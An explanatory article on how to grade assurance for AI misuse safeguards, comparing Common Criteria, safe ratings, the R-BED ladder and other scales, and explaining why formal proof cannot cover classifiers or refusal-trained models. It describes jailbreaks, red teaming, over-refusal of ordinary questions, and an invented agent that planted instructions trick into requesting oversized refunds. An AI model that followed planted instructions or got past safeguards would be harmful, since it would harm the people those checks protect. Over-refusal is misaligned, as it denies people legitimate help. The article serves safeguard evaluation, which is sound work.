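# Assurance levels for AI safeguards that can be tested but not formally verified

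## Safeguards, and what an assurance level says about them

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers safeguards against misuse, meaning attempts by users to get harmful information or actions out of a model. Three kinds are common. Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that check the assistant's inputs or outputs and block those they flag as harmful. In monitoring, software or people review how the system is used so that misuse can be detected and addressed.

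Nobody can prove mathematically that any of these safeguards works, but a developer can offer evidence, such as reasons to expect the design to hold, test results, reports from people who tried to break it, and the record of use since release. An assurance level is a grade for how well that evidence supports the claim that a safeguard is as effective as its developer says. Terms for safeguards vary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, uses "mitigation" for a wider family of measures that includes these three, and writers on risk management often prefer "control".

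### One harmful request, from typing to account ban

Suppose someone opens an account with an AI assistant and asks for help making a chemical weapon. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's defences in enough detail to trace what happens next. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Clymer and colleagues chose safeguards they expected leading AI companies to use.

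An input classifier checks the request first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* and compares this kind of tool to the one that labels spam in an email filter. If the classifier labels the request harmful, the system logs the incident and rejects the request before it reaches the assistant.

Developers build classifiers in several ways, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the trade-offs. An ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful is quick to set up, but it adds expense and delay to every message it checks. A model trained specifically for this task takes longer to develop but is cheaper to run. A probe, a small classifier that uses the assistant's internal computations instead of the text, is cheaper still, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new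 version of the assistant. Whichever they choose, developers also have to set a threshold for what to block. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, such as questions about chemistry homework.

If this request gets through, it reaches the assistant, where the defence is the model's own training. Clymer and colleagues' developer has trained the assistant to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that rules out answers that might aid large-scale harm. Other methods give the model examples of good refusals to imitate, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on classifiers for Google's Gemini models, calls such training the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this is because the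 training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, so a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to. Developers who strengthen the training run into over-refusal, where the model refuses to answer ordinary medical questions.

If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the request and reply together and blocks any reply it classifies as harmful. Checking both matters because a request can look harmless without the reply.

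The next safeguard is monitoring. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the logged incidents are bad enough, a person reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The ban works only because the developer also checks identities, which makes it hard to return under a new account. Real services use similar measures. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, for example, lists automated detection, reports from other users, human review of flagged content and account restrictions.

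As Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out, developers can use larger and better classifiers for monitoring than for real-time safeguards, because no user is waiting for them to finish. But by the time an offline system flags a conversation, the user may already have the answer. Monitoring should therefore be judged by whether somebody notices soon enough to act, rather than by whether harmful help gets out, which is the test for a blocking safeguard.

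OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the release of a model that the company rates as critically capable in cybersecurity, describes the same stack: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, offline detection, and disruption of the people behind an attack. The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Anthropic lets some manually vetted users work without the real-time classifiers. Two people can therefore use the same model under quite different safeguards, so anyone making a claim about how well the safeguards work has to specify the configuration.

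The usual reason for using several layers of safeguards is that a second layer can prevent harm when the first fails (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). How much the second layer helps depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons. Suppose the input classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and the model answers one in five. If these failures were independent, both layers would fail on one harmful request in fifty. But a wording that gets past the classifier may get past the model too, and in the worst case both fail on one in ten, which is no better than the classifier alone. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating deployed AI systems that has not yet been tested empirically, recommends assuming only that the joint failure rate lies between zero and that worst case, unless someone has demonstrated that the layers fail independently.

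### Threat models, jailbreaks and red teams

A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not slow a funded laboratory, so any claim that a safeguard is effective must say against whom. The threat model states who the attacker is, what skill, access, time and money they have, and what they want to do. The AI Security Institute advises developers to name the attackers when they write down what a safeguard must achieve.

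Clymer and colleagues defend against a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks. Anthropic's report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and focuses on people with a basic scientific or technical education. Anthropic expects them to need weeks or months of guidance and dozens of queries. This expectation shapes the rest of the report, because an attacker who needs sustained help gains little from one lucky answer and must find a way past the safeguards that keeps working. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough, and that it is not confident about how likely such cases are. A good rating under this threat model would therefore be little evidence of protection against an attacker who needs a single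 answer.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and it is the most worrying kind under Anthropic's threat model. Definitions vary in strictness, which affects how to read a claim that nobody has found one. Clymer and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to produce the same response that unrestricted access would. Anthropic looks for detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain, and treats both coverage and quality as matters of degree. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* requires only that the jailbreak work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. A technique that succeeds on nine questions in ten, but with somewhat less detailed answers than the unprotected model would give, fails Clymer and colleagues'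 definition and probably meets AI Frontiers'.

To find jailbreaks before attackers do, developers engage a red team, a group of people who try to break a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, by the interaction between the expert and the model. A red-teamer who gets a refusal can try something else. Clymer and colleagues want the team to have at least the means that the threat model assumes the attacker has. If three contractors fail to break a safeguard in an afternoon, a developer worried about attackers with two months has learned very little.

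### A good lock nobody has tried

Suppose one lock has a superb mechanism and a hardened steel body, but nobody has ever tried to open it without the key. Another is a cheap padlock that twenty people, some of them professional locksmiths, have each spent a day attacking. Every locksmith opened it within a minute.

The first lock is more effective than the padlock, but the buyer has no way of knowing that. The buyer knows a great deal about the padlock, all of it unfavorable. Effectiveness is a property of the lock, while assurance is a property of the evidence about it. Better steel would make the padlock more effective, but testing it against a twenty-first attacker would only add to what people know about it.

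One can therefore be highly assured that a safeguard is poor. Srivastava allows for this by giving each claim about a system a status. A claim is "Supported", within stated limits, if adequate evidence backs it, "Refuted" if the evidence shows a violation, and "Unresolved" if the evidence is not enough to decide either way. A fourth status covers claims that do not apply. The claim that the padlock will hold off a locksmith for an hour is Refuted. The same claim about the untested lock is Unresolved, which Srivastava insists does not mean safe. It does not mean unsafe either, since the untested lock in this example is excellent.

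The padlock can still earn a favourable grade if its maker claims less for it, for example that it keeps out a passer-by with no tools for two minutes. That claim may well be true, and the day of attacks by the amateurs among the twenty may support it strongly. An assurance level is therefore meaningful only alongside the claim it grades, and that claim has to include the threat model. Without the claim, a reader cannot tell whether a favourable level reflects a strong safeguard or a modest claim about a weak one.

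Grading schemes do not always separate the two quantities. On Srivastava's own four-step ladder of assurance, a safeguard stays at the second step, "Designed", if it has been measured and missed its target, or if its design has passed review but nobody has measured it. The padlock and the fine lock would therefore share a step. To know to avoid the padlock, the buyer would have to check the separate status, which would be Refuted for the padlock and Unresolved for the fine lock.

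### Two meanings of "verified"

Much of the confusion about ratings comes from the word "verify", which means different things in different fields. In mathematics and computer science, formally verifying a system means proving that it meets a written specification for every input, under stated assumptions. In auditing, verifying a claim means having someone other than the claimant confirm it.

Srivastava's top step is called "Verified" in the auditor's sense, meaning that an independent party has confirmed the evidence that the safeguard works. That party can belong to the same company if it has its own reporting line. The same paper also uses the word in its formal sense when it mentions "formal or analytical verification" as one kind of evidence among several. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of outside audit for AI companies, reserves "continuous verification"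 for the highest level, where auditors would be able to detect active attempts at deception. The term there refers to how confident an auditor may be rather than to mathematical proof. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word even more loosely, for assessments that developers may carry out on their own safeguards.

A company can formally verify its own software without showing anyone the proof, and an outside laboratory can confirm the results of a red-team exercise without proving anything mathematically. Both can be called verification, so "formally verified" and "independently checked" are much harder to misread than "verified". The two differ in practice on inputs that nobody tried. If an outsider confirms that a classifier blocked every request in a test, the finding applies to those requests, and the next user may type one unlike any of them. A formal proof would cover that request too,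 so far as the specification captured what counts as harmful. The difficulty of writing such a specification is a large part of why these safeguards cannot be formally verified.

### Deciding how far to rely on a safeguard

According to the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practice, a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable for release. An auditor has to decide whether the developer's evidence supports its claim, sometimes with only a few weeks and limited access to non-public information. A regulator has to treat several companies alike, and so needs comparable results from them.

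Waiting for certainty is not a serious option for any of them. Anthropic rejects the idea that its own standard requires safeguards to be 100% effective. The standard provides for monitoring and rapid repair, which would make little sense if the safeguards were expected never to fail, and perfection would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic instead uses a qualitative test, which is to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. In its view, nobody can yet make confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer estimate the expected harm anyway and compare it with a fixed limit. Their estimate draws on surveys of expert opinion, so it still depends on judgement, but it expresses that judgement in figures that a critic can dispute one at a time. That seems a real advantage,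 as long as nobody mistakes the figures for measurements.

Caution can also get in the way of legitimate use. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under its own framework, but warned in the same announcement that they would at first create more friction than the company intends and could interrupt legitimate defensive work. A decision-maker can lose such uses by trusting a good safeguard too little, or allow harm by trusting a poor one too much. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare between models. Several groups have published scales intended to provide one.

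## Scales that grade how far a safeguard can be trusted

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires more analysis of how a product works for higher grades, including mathematical analysis for the highest. UL 687, an American standard for burglary-resistant safes, instead bases its grades on timed attacks by people using tools. Most of the scales that researchers have since proposed for AI systems are more like UL 687, although some keep parts of the Common Criteria approach.

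### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (2022), to which government agencies from twelve countries contributed, defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. EAL1 is called "functionally tested", EAL2 "structurally tested", EAL3 "methodically tested and checked", and EAL4 "methodically designed, tested and reviewed". EAL5 and EAL6 involve semi-formal methods, in which developers describe the product in a restricted notation with defined meanings. Only EAL7 is called "formally verified design and tested". The text is also an international standard, which ISO (2026) reissued in April. The final draft of that edition, ISO (2025), keeps the names of the top two levels.

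EAL1 is for products that face no serious threat. Evaluators test the product against its specification, search public sources for possible weaknesses and try some attacks. They can do this cheaply and without the developer's help. The results give useful but limited evidence that the product behaves as its documentation describes.

Each higher level tightens existing requirements or adds new kinds. Evaluators examine the design from EAL2 and the implementation, such as source code, from EAL4. At EAL6 the developer must supply a formal model of the product's security policy, and at EAL7 also formal versions of the specification and high-level design. A developer can add requirements to a level but can't claim the level with any of its parts missing. The scale balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it, so a buyer with modest security needs has no reason to pay for EAL7.

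The vulnerability analysis requirement directly concerns attacks and has its own steps, numbered 1 to 5. Higher steps require the product to resist attackers with greater attack potential. Evaluators calculate attack potential by assigning points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment that an attack requires, then adding them up. An attack that occupies several specialists for months with custom-built equipment scores much higher than one that an amateur could finish alone in a day using public information.

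EAL1 includes step 1 of the vulnerability analysis, EAL2 and EAL3 include step 2, EAL4 includes step 3, and EAL5 includes step 4. EAL6 and EAL7 both include step 5, so the assumed attacker is equally strong at both levels. EAL7 adds formal work on the design and fuller independent testing.

Attack potential is probably the most useful part of Common Criteria for AI safeguards, because a red team can record its hours, skills and access without a formal proof. The rest transfers badly, because an evaluator can tell from a firewall's design which traffic it will stop, but cannot use a description of how a classifier was built and trained to predict which requests it will block. Developers of AI safeguards would probably have difficulty meeting the design requirements even at the lower levels, which do not require a formal proof.

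### Safes rated in minutes

Under UL 687, testers attack a sample safe with a stated set of tools, and no grade requires a proof. The rating combines the tools with the working time, which counts only the minutes testers spend working on the safe. A TL-15 safe resists common hand tools and power tools for fifteen minutes, and a TL-30 safe resists a larger set for thirty. Heavier classes add cutting torches and, beyond those, explosives.

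TL-30 has an advantage over an EAL number because the grade includes the threat model. Its definition specifies both the attacker's tools and the time allowed for the attack. The padlock maker in the earlier example had to state separately that the lock was only meant to stop a passer-by with no tools.

Burglary differs from attacks on AI safeguards in two ways. A safe that resists for thirty minutes is useful because somebody may turn up before the burglar has finished, but a person attacking a chatbot from home has no such deadline unless monitoring flags the account and the developer bans it. A second burglar with the same tools also needs about as long as the first, whereas a universal jailbreak can be copied and used by others straight away. A safe-style rating for an AI safeguard would have to state whether each attacker must repeat the work.

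### The control assurance ladder

Srivastava designed the control assurance ladder for AI systems as part of the R-BED evaluation framework. R-BED calls a safeguard a "control", though it defines the term more narrowly. The ladder has four levels, and a safeguard has to pass the test at each level before the next one counts.

- L0, Present: the safeguard exists and somebody has recorded it.
- L1, Designed: reviewers have examined the design and found that something outside the model's judgement enforces the safeguard, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safe, meaning that a breakdown blocks the action instead of letting it through.
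- L2, Observed: testers have measured how well the safeguard works under stated challenge conditions, and the results meet thresholds that somebody fixed before the test.
- L3, Verified: an independent party has confirmed the evidence of effectiveness.

At L2, the measured rate must meet the threshold even at the pessimistic end of its margin of error. Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The company will tolerate a success rate of at most 10% when testers try to force through an oversized refund. None of 25 attempts succeeds, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs up to 13.7%, so the result misses the threshold. The company then adds a check on its own server that rejects oversized refunds whatever the model requests. An independent reviewer makes 60 attempts, none succeeds, and the upper bound falls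 to 6.0%. The server check would then qualify for L3, provided that its design had also passed review.

Srivastava lets whoever runs the system choose the threshold. In the refund example, a 10% ceiling is good enough only for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and a general release would need a far lower one. Two safeguards can therefore both be rated L2 even if one has met a 10% ceiling and the other a 0.1% ceiling.

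For severe or irreversible harms, a safeguard must reach L2 before a developer may rely on it, and Srivastava expects L3. The severity rating ignores safeguards, so a developer cannot lower this requirement by showing that the safeguard is good. For example, help with a chemical weapon is rated severe no matter how rarely anyone obtains it.

All of this is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has validated it. Srivastava labels the ladder a proposed extension, has released no software for it, and lists seven hypotheses that others would need to test. One is that independent testers find failures that the building team misses, which is the main reason for having L3. Another is that measured effectiveness predicts how well a safeguard later contains failures in operation. If that is false, L2 means very little. Srivastava also concedes that a system could satisfy every rule in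 the framework and still be unsafe if the tests behind the record were poor.

### Why refusal training cannot climb it

Refusal training cannot reach L1, because it shapes the model's own judgement and L1 requires enforcement outside that judgement. It is at L0 at best, and it may not belong on the ladder at all, since Srivastava defines a deployment control as a mechanism outside the model's own judgement.

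Because the levels are cumulative, no test result can change this. If a red team attacks a model for six months and never gets a harmful answer, the model's refusal training still stays at L0. A separate classifier that passed design review but failed its tests badly stays at L1, one step higher.

There is a reason for the rule, and the refund agent shows it. When the independent reviewer repeated the tests, planted instructions still tricked the model into requesting oversized refunds. No money went out, because the server refused to pay. Srivastava expresses the general idea as a product of three factors, where F is a failure, H is harm that results from it, and S is the severity of that harm:

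$$E[\text{loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid H, F]$$

Better training makes the model fail less often, while a control outside the model usually reduces the share of failures that cause harm. In an invented example, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, and 80% of those failures cause harm averaging 60 currency units. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. Adding a server-side limit leaves the failure rate at 4% but cuts the share that cause harm to 1%. The average harm rises to 70 units, but the expected loss falls to 0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028 units per session.

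Under R-BED, results from testing refusals still count as evidence about the model's failure rate, but they never raise the safeguard's level. A developer can claim that the model answers less than a stated share of harmful requests, and that claim would get the status "Supported", within stated limits, after enough tests without a failure.

The rule is easier to defend for refunds than for harmful advice. A server can compare a refund with a limit, but another model usually has to judge whether an answer about chemistry is harmful. A separate classifier seems to satisfy the wording of L1, since the assistant cannot overrule it, but it makes the same sort of judgement as the assistant, and the same clever wording may fool both. A probe is even harder to assign a level, because it is separate from the model it checks but depends on that model's internal computations. Srivastava's eight types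 of control include tool authorisation, human approval, containment and logging, but not content classifiers.

This ladder ranks safeguards more by their separation from the model than by their performance in tests. Separation is a reasonable sign that two safeguards will not fail together, but it is not evidence that either works. Anyone using the ladder to compare refusal training with a classifier should also look at the test results.

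### Grading the evidence separately

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, propose a scale for privacy controls in AI features built into phones and computers. They do not address misuse, but they deal with missing evidence more carefully than Srivastava's ladder does. Each control gets a level from 0 to 3 (absent, nominal, feature-specific or robust), and its evidence gets a separate grade from E1 to E4. E1 is a statement of policy. E2 is a design description or a configuration that somebody can inspect. E3 is a record of an actual run, or a completed evaluation of limited scope. E4 is a full validation package, including negative tests (attempts at things the control should prevent), an account of coverage and uncertainty, and repeat tests after the system changes.

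A control needs E4 evidence to reach level 3. An assessor may give level 0 only on positive evidence that the control is absent or that the system contradicts it. If nobody knows, the control is "undetermined". On Srivastava's ladder, the fine lock that nobody had tried and the padlock that everybody could open were on the same step. On this scale, the fine lock would get credit for its design, and the assessor would record that no test evidence supported it.

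Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, applied the scale to four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft, using public documentation. Of the 20 ratings, eleven were level 1, three were level 2 and six were undetermined. None reached level 3 because the public documents contained none of the validation that level 3 requires. The ratings describe what the documents support and do not measure how well the features protect users.

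Systems with the same ratings can also differ in ways that a customer might care a great deal about. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on Apple's servers, received the same five ratings as Microsoft's Recall, which stores snapshots of what was on a user's screen. Both earned level 2 on data retention, Apple for specifying that it does not keep the requests, and Microsoft for listing what Recall keeps and setting rules for how long.

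Chung and Badhe also compared two people's ratings, which matched on 19 of 20 items. This is limited evidence that the scale is reliable, because one rater was an author who had designed it, the other was a colleague from the same company, and 12 of the 20 items belonged to categories where every system got the same answer. Chung and Badhe draw no conclusion about how reliably outside raters would agree.

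### Formal proof in the middle of a scale

Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, grade only evidence, using two scales at once. They study bias in AI systems, meaning distorted or unfair results. They compare AI verification with medicine before it had agreed rankings of evidence, because people accept that some kinds of evidence are stronger than others but have no shared ranking of them.

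One scale covers internal validity, the extent to which a system's behaviour follows from its intended design. At I1, the evidence is performance figures on a particular dataset. I2 adds checks that data, model and objectives fit together throughout development. I3 covers formal proofs and other close analysis of a system's structure. I4, the highest level, combines evidence about performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty.

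Formal proof earns I3, one step below the top, and other methods can earn I3 too. This makes sense for bias, because proving that a component follows its specification doesn't show that the training data represent the people who will use the system. A system can also follow its objective perfectly even if that objective was badly chosen.

The other scale covers external validity, which is whether the behaviour persists outside the laboratory. E1 is simulation and E2 is benchmarking. E3 is testing in realistic settings, such as trials with users, and E4 combines outside testing with access to the system's inner workings. E5 is long-term monitoring of the system in use. Maghool and Ceravolo's E-levels are unrelated to Chung and Badhe's evidence grades, which also use the letter E.

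Maghool and Ceravolo think traditional AI systems usually reach about I3 and E2, and generative systems about I2 and E3. They describe the two hierarchies as a first attempt, and the text has some inconsistencies, such as mentioning a level I5 when the published scale stops at I4.

Most evidence about misuse safeguards would fit the external scale easily. A fixed set of harmful requests is a benchmark, so it belongs at E2, and a red team working against the finished product under realistic conditions might count as E3. The top level, long-term monitoring, is harder to apply to misuse. It may well be the strongest evidence about bias, because people whom a biased system treats unfairly usually have no reason to conceal it, so complaints and records of outcomes can build up over the years. But someone who has got past a misuse safeguard has every reason to stay out of the monitoring data, so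 a year without recorded incidents might mean that nobody succeeded or that nobody noticed. Long-term monitoring may therefore not be the strongest evidence about misuse.

Both scales also grade evidence by its kind, regardless of the results, so a year of careful monitoring would count as E5 even if it found failures every day.

### What developers say would be enough

In a safety framework, an AI company describes how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, and when its safeguards suffice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

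Some of the criteria concern the rule that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a certain standard. A framework should set out what that standard is. OpenAI scored highest for stating it in words, with 75%, because it named three targets: resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring that detects harmful use, and access restricted to vetted users. Anthropic scored 50%. Its standard for models at the level it calls ASL-3 is that realistic attackers should be highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. Meta scored 10% because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

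No company scored above 10% for stating the standard in figures. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what they were looking for. Such a figure would make a promise easier to check, but it leaves out the threat model. An attacker who fails can usually try again, and a 1% chance per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, as Srivastava calculates in another context. A developer would also have to state whose attempts it counted and how many one attacker could make.

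The frameworks are also weak on how a company would show that it had met its own standard. Six companies shared the best score, 25%. Amazon and Microsoft commit to re-evaluating models with the safeguards in place. Anthropic and Meta commit to stress tests, although Meta does so only for models it is not considering for external release. Google DeepMind describes an internal process for judging how effective its safeguards are, and OpenAI lists possible assessments without committing to them. Stelling and colleagues call what is missing "proof", by which they mean convincing evidence in advance, not mathematical proof. Outside confirmation is rarer still. OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% for describing some external check, but both leave it optional.

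The standards are firmer for protecting the model from theft. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to an existing scale, the security levels from the research institute RAND. Amazon scored 50% for evidence that its security measures suffice, because it uses formal methods to verify some of them. At least one framework therefore includes formal verification, but for the computer security around a model rather than for the safeguards that limit what the model may say.

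OpenAI and Anthropic also leave room to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. A safeguard could therefore go from inadequate to adequate without any improvement or new evidence about it.

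Stelling and colleagues based these scores only on the frameworks, not on model documentation or research papers, so a company may do more than its score suggests, or less than its framework promises. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework.

### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it grades | What moves a safeguard up | Does the top require proof? |
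|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL1–EAL7 | Assurance in a computer product | Deeper analysis of the design, more testing, resistance to stronger attackers | Yes, for the design |
| UL 687 safe ratings | Resistance to a stated set of tools | Longer working time, heavier tools | No |
| Srivastava, L0–L3 | Assurance in a control outside the model | Design review, then measured results, then independent confirmation | No, but proof can serve as evidence |
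| Chung and Badhe, 0–3 | Privacy controls in built-in AI features | More specific controls, then enforcement, negative tests and retests after updates | No |
| Maghool and Ceravolo, I1–I4 | Evidence about how a system works inside | Broader and better integrated analysis | No, proof sits at I3 |
| Maghool and Ceravolo, E1–E5 | Evidence about behaviour in real use | More realistic conditions, longer observation | No |
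| Developers' frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues describe them | Whether safeguards suffice for a dangerous capability | No common steps; mostly re-evaluation and stress tests | No |

Levels on one scale cannot be converted, even roughly, into levels on another. Common Criteria includes independent testing from its lowest level, EAL1, while Srivastava's scale does not require independent confirmation until L3. A safeguard tested only by its own developer could therefore reach L2, the second-highest level on Srivastava's scale, without meeting a basic condition of EAL1. The AI Assurance Levels instead grade outside audits of AI companies, based on how much the auditors can see and how confident they can be.

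The scales also treat updates differently. Chung and Badhe require retesting after a change for the top level. Srivastava handles change separately from the levels, by listing the components each piece of evidence depends on. A change to one of them can leave the evidence valid, call for a review or a retest, or invalidate it, depending on how big the change is and how heavily the evidence relies on that component. Common Criteria separates the assurance a product has at the end of an evaluation from the work of maintaining that assurance during use. If a developer retrained a classifier every month, the same earlier test results would count for different amounts on each scale.

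Common Criteria is the only scale in the table that reserves its top level for products with a formally verified design, though the levels in the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme also lead up to formal proof.

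## What formal proof gives, and why it does not reach these safeguards

An operating-system kernel is the software with unrestricted access to a computer's hardware, so a mistake in it can undo every other protection on the machine. The developers of seL4, a very small kernel, have proved mathematically that its code matches a written specification. Their work shows what formal verification provides and what it requires, but the method does not work for a classifier or a refusal-trained model.

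### What the seL4 team proved

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel. They started from an abstract specification, which sets out in formal logic what the kernel does whenever a program makes a request or the hardware interrupts it. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The program that runs is the level below both specifications. It has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor more directly.

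The proof connects these layers by showing that every step the program can take corresponds to a step that the specification allows. Let $R$ be a relation that matches states of the specification with states of the program. If the program is in state $s$, the specification is in a matching state $\sigma$, and the program can move to $s'$, then the specification must allow a move to some state $\sigma'$ that matches $s'$:

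$$R(\sigma, s)\ \wedge\ (s \to s')\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, \sigma' :\ (\sigma \to \sigma')\ \wedge\ R(\sigma', s')$$

If this holds for every possible step, the program can never do anything that the specification excludes. Klein and colleagues let user programs do anything in their model, so the result also covers programs written to attack the kernel. Under the proof's assumptions, no such program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take control of it with a malformed request. Classifier developers would want a similar result because it would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet.

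People had to write the proof, although a computer checked every step. It came to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Klein and colleagues report that the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries, many of them reusable, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years. They also estimated that certifying seL4 at EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria level, would cost $87 million at the industry's usual rate and give far less assurance than the proof.

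Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had turned up 16. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or places somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although defects have turned up in unverified parts, including the version for several processor cores. This is the developers' own count, but the contrast between verified and unverified parts of the same kernel is fairly persuasive.

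### What the proof leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted that the hardware works, that nobody has tampered with it, and that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct. It starts once the kernel is up and running, so it omits about 1,200 lines of code that load it. The 2009 proof also relied on the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the translation.

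Other assumptions concern the rest of the computer. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel, so somebody also has to verify the software that controls them. The proof that secrets do not leak between programs does not cover leaks through timing, such as when one program learns something from how long another takes.

The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the cynic's point that a proof like theirs shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to check. Even a perfect specification would not stop an administrator from giving the wrong program permission to read a file.

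Changes can also take a lot of work to verify. One new request type took a day to build and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because proofs elsewhere in the kernel relied on facts that were no longer true after the change.

### What a proof about a classifier would need

To prove something similar about a chemical-weapons classifier, a developer would first have to define "harmful". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract its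 beliefs from the network. People also disagree about which borderline cases are harmful.

Compliance with a simpler rule would be easier to prove. A few lines of code can guarantee that a reply never contains any name on a list of chemicals, but a reply can be dangerous without containing any of those names, and a school textbook contains many of them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once somebody optimises against it, as an attacker does.

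A company could also define harmful requests as those that a panel of experts would label harmful. This definition works for testing, since the panel can label the test requests, but it cannot support a proof about every request, because nobody knows what the panel would decide about requests it has not seen.

The size of the network is another obstacle. A neural network is an exact mathematical function, so in principle people can prove things about it. A common component, the ReLU unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier that checked both cases for every unit would have up to $2^n$ combinations to check for $n$ units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Practical verifiers rule out many combinations at once or calculate bounds on the network's output, but these bounds usually get looser with each layer until they are too loose to prove anything useful.

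Formal proof methods have worked on small networks with a narrow task, such as using a few numbers to advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Language models have billions of parameters, and developers often build classifiers from them. No published verifier comes close to proving a useful property of a network that size for every possible message.

The seL4 team could also write code that was easy to verify. They avoided several features of C and split the proof function by function. Training produces a network without such divisions, and retraining can change nearly every number in it.

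Proving which requests a probe will flag requires reasoning about the whole model, even when the probe itself is simple. The simplest kind multiplies some of the model's internal values by fixed weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so anyone can work out exactly which internal values it will flag. But a proof about requests would also have to establish which internal values the model produces for each request.

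Robustness certificates set a more modest goal. A certificate for an input $x$ guarantees that the classifier $f$ gives the same answer for every input $x'$ within a distance $r$:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r\ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

For an image, the distance might be a small change in brightness. For text, it might be the number of words swapped for synonyms from a fixed list. If a request has 20 words with four synonyms each, a certificate for up to three swaps covers 76,080 variants, far more than a red team would write by hand. It does not cover the same request in French or rewritten from scratch. The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier gives each variant the same answer as the original, so if the classifier wrongly let the original through, it will wrongly let all 76,080 variants through too.

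### Theoretical limits on filters

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that some filters that judge text by its meaning could not work reliably, however much engineers improved them. One of its results concerns text that contains computer programs. It relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that blocked exactly the programs with harmful behaviour would be such an algorithm, so it cannot exist.

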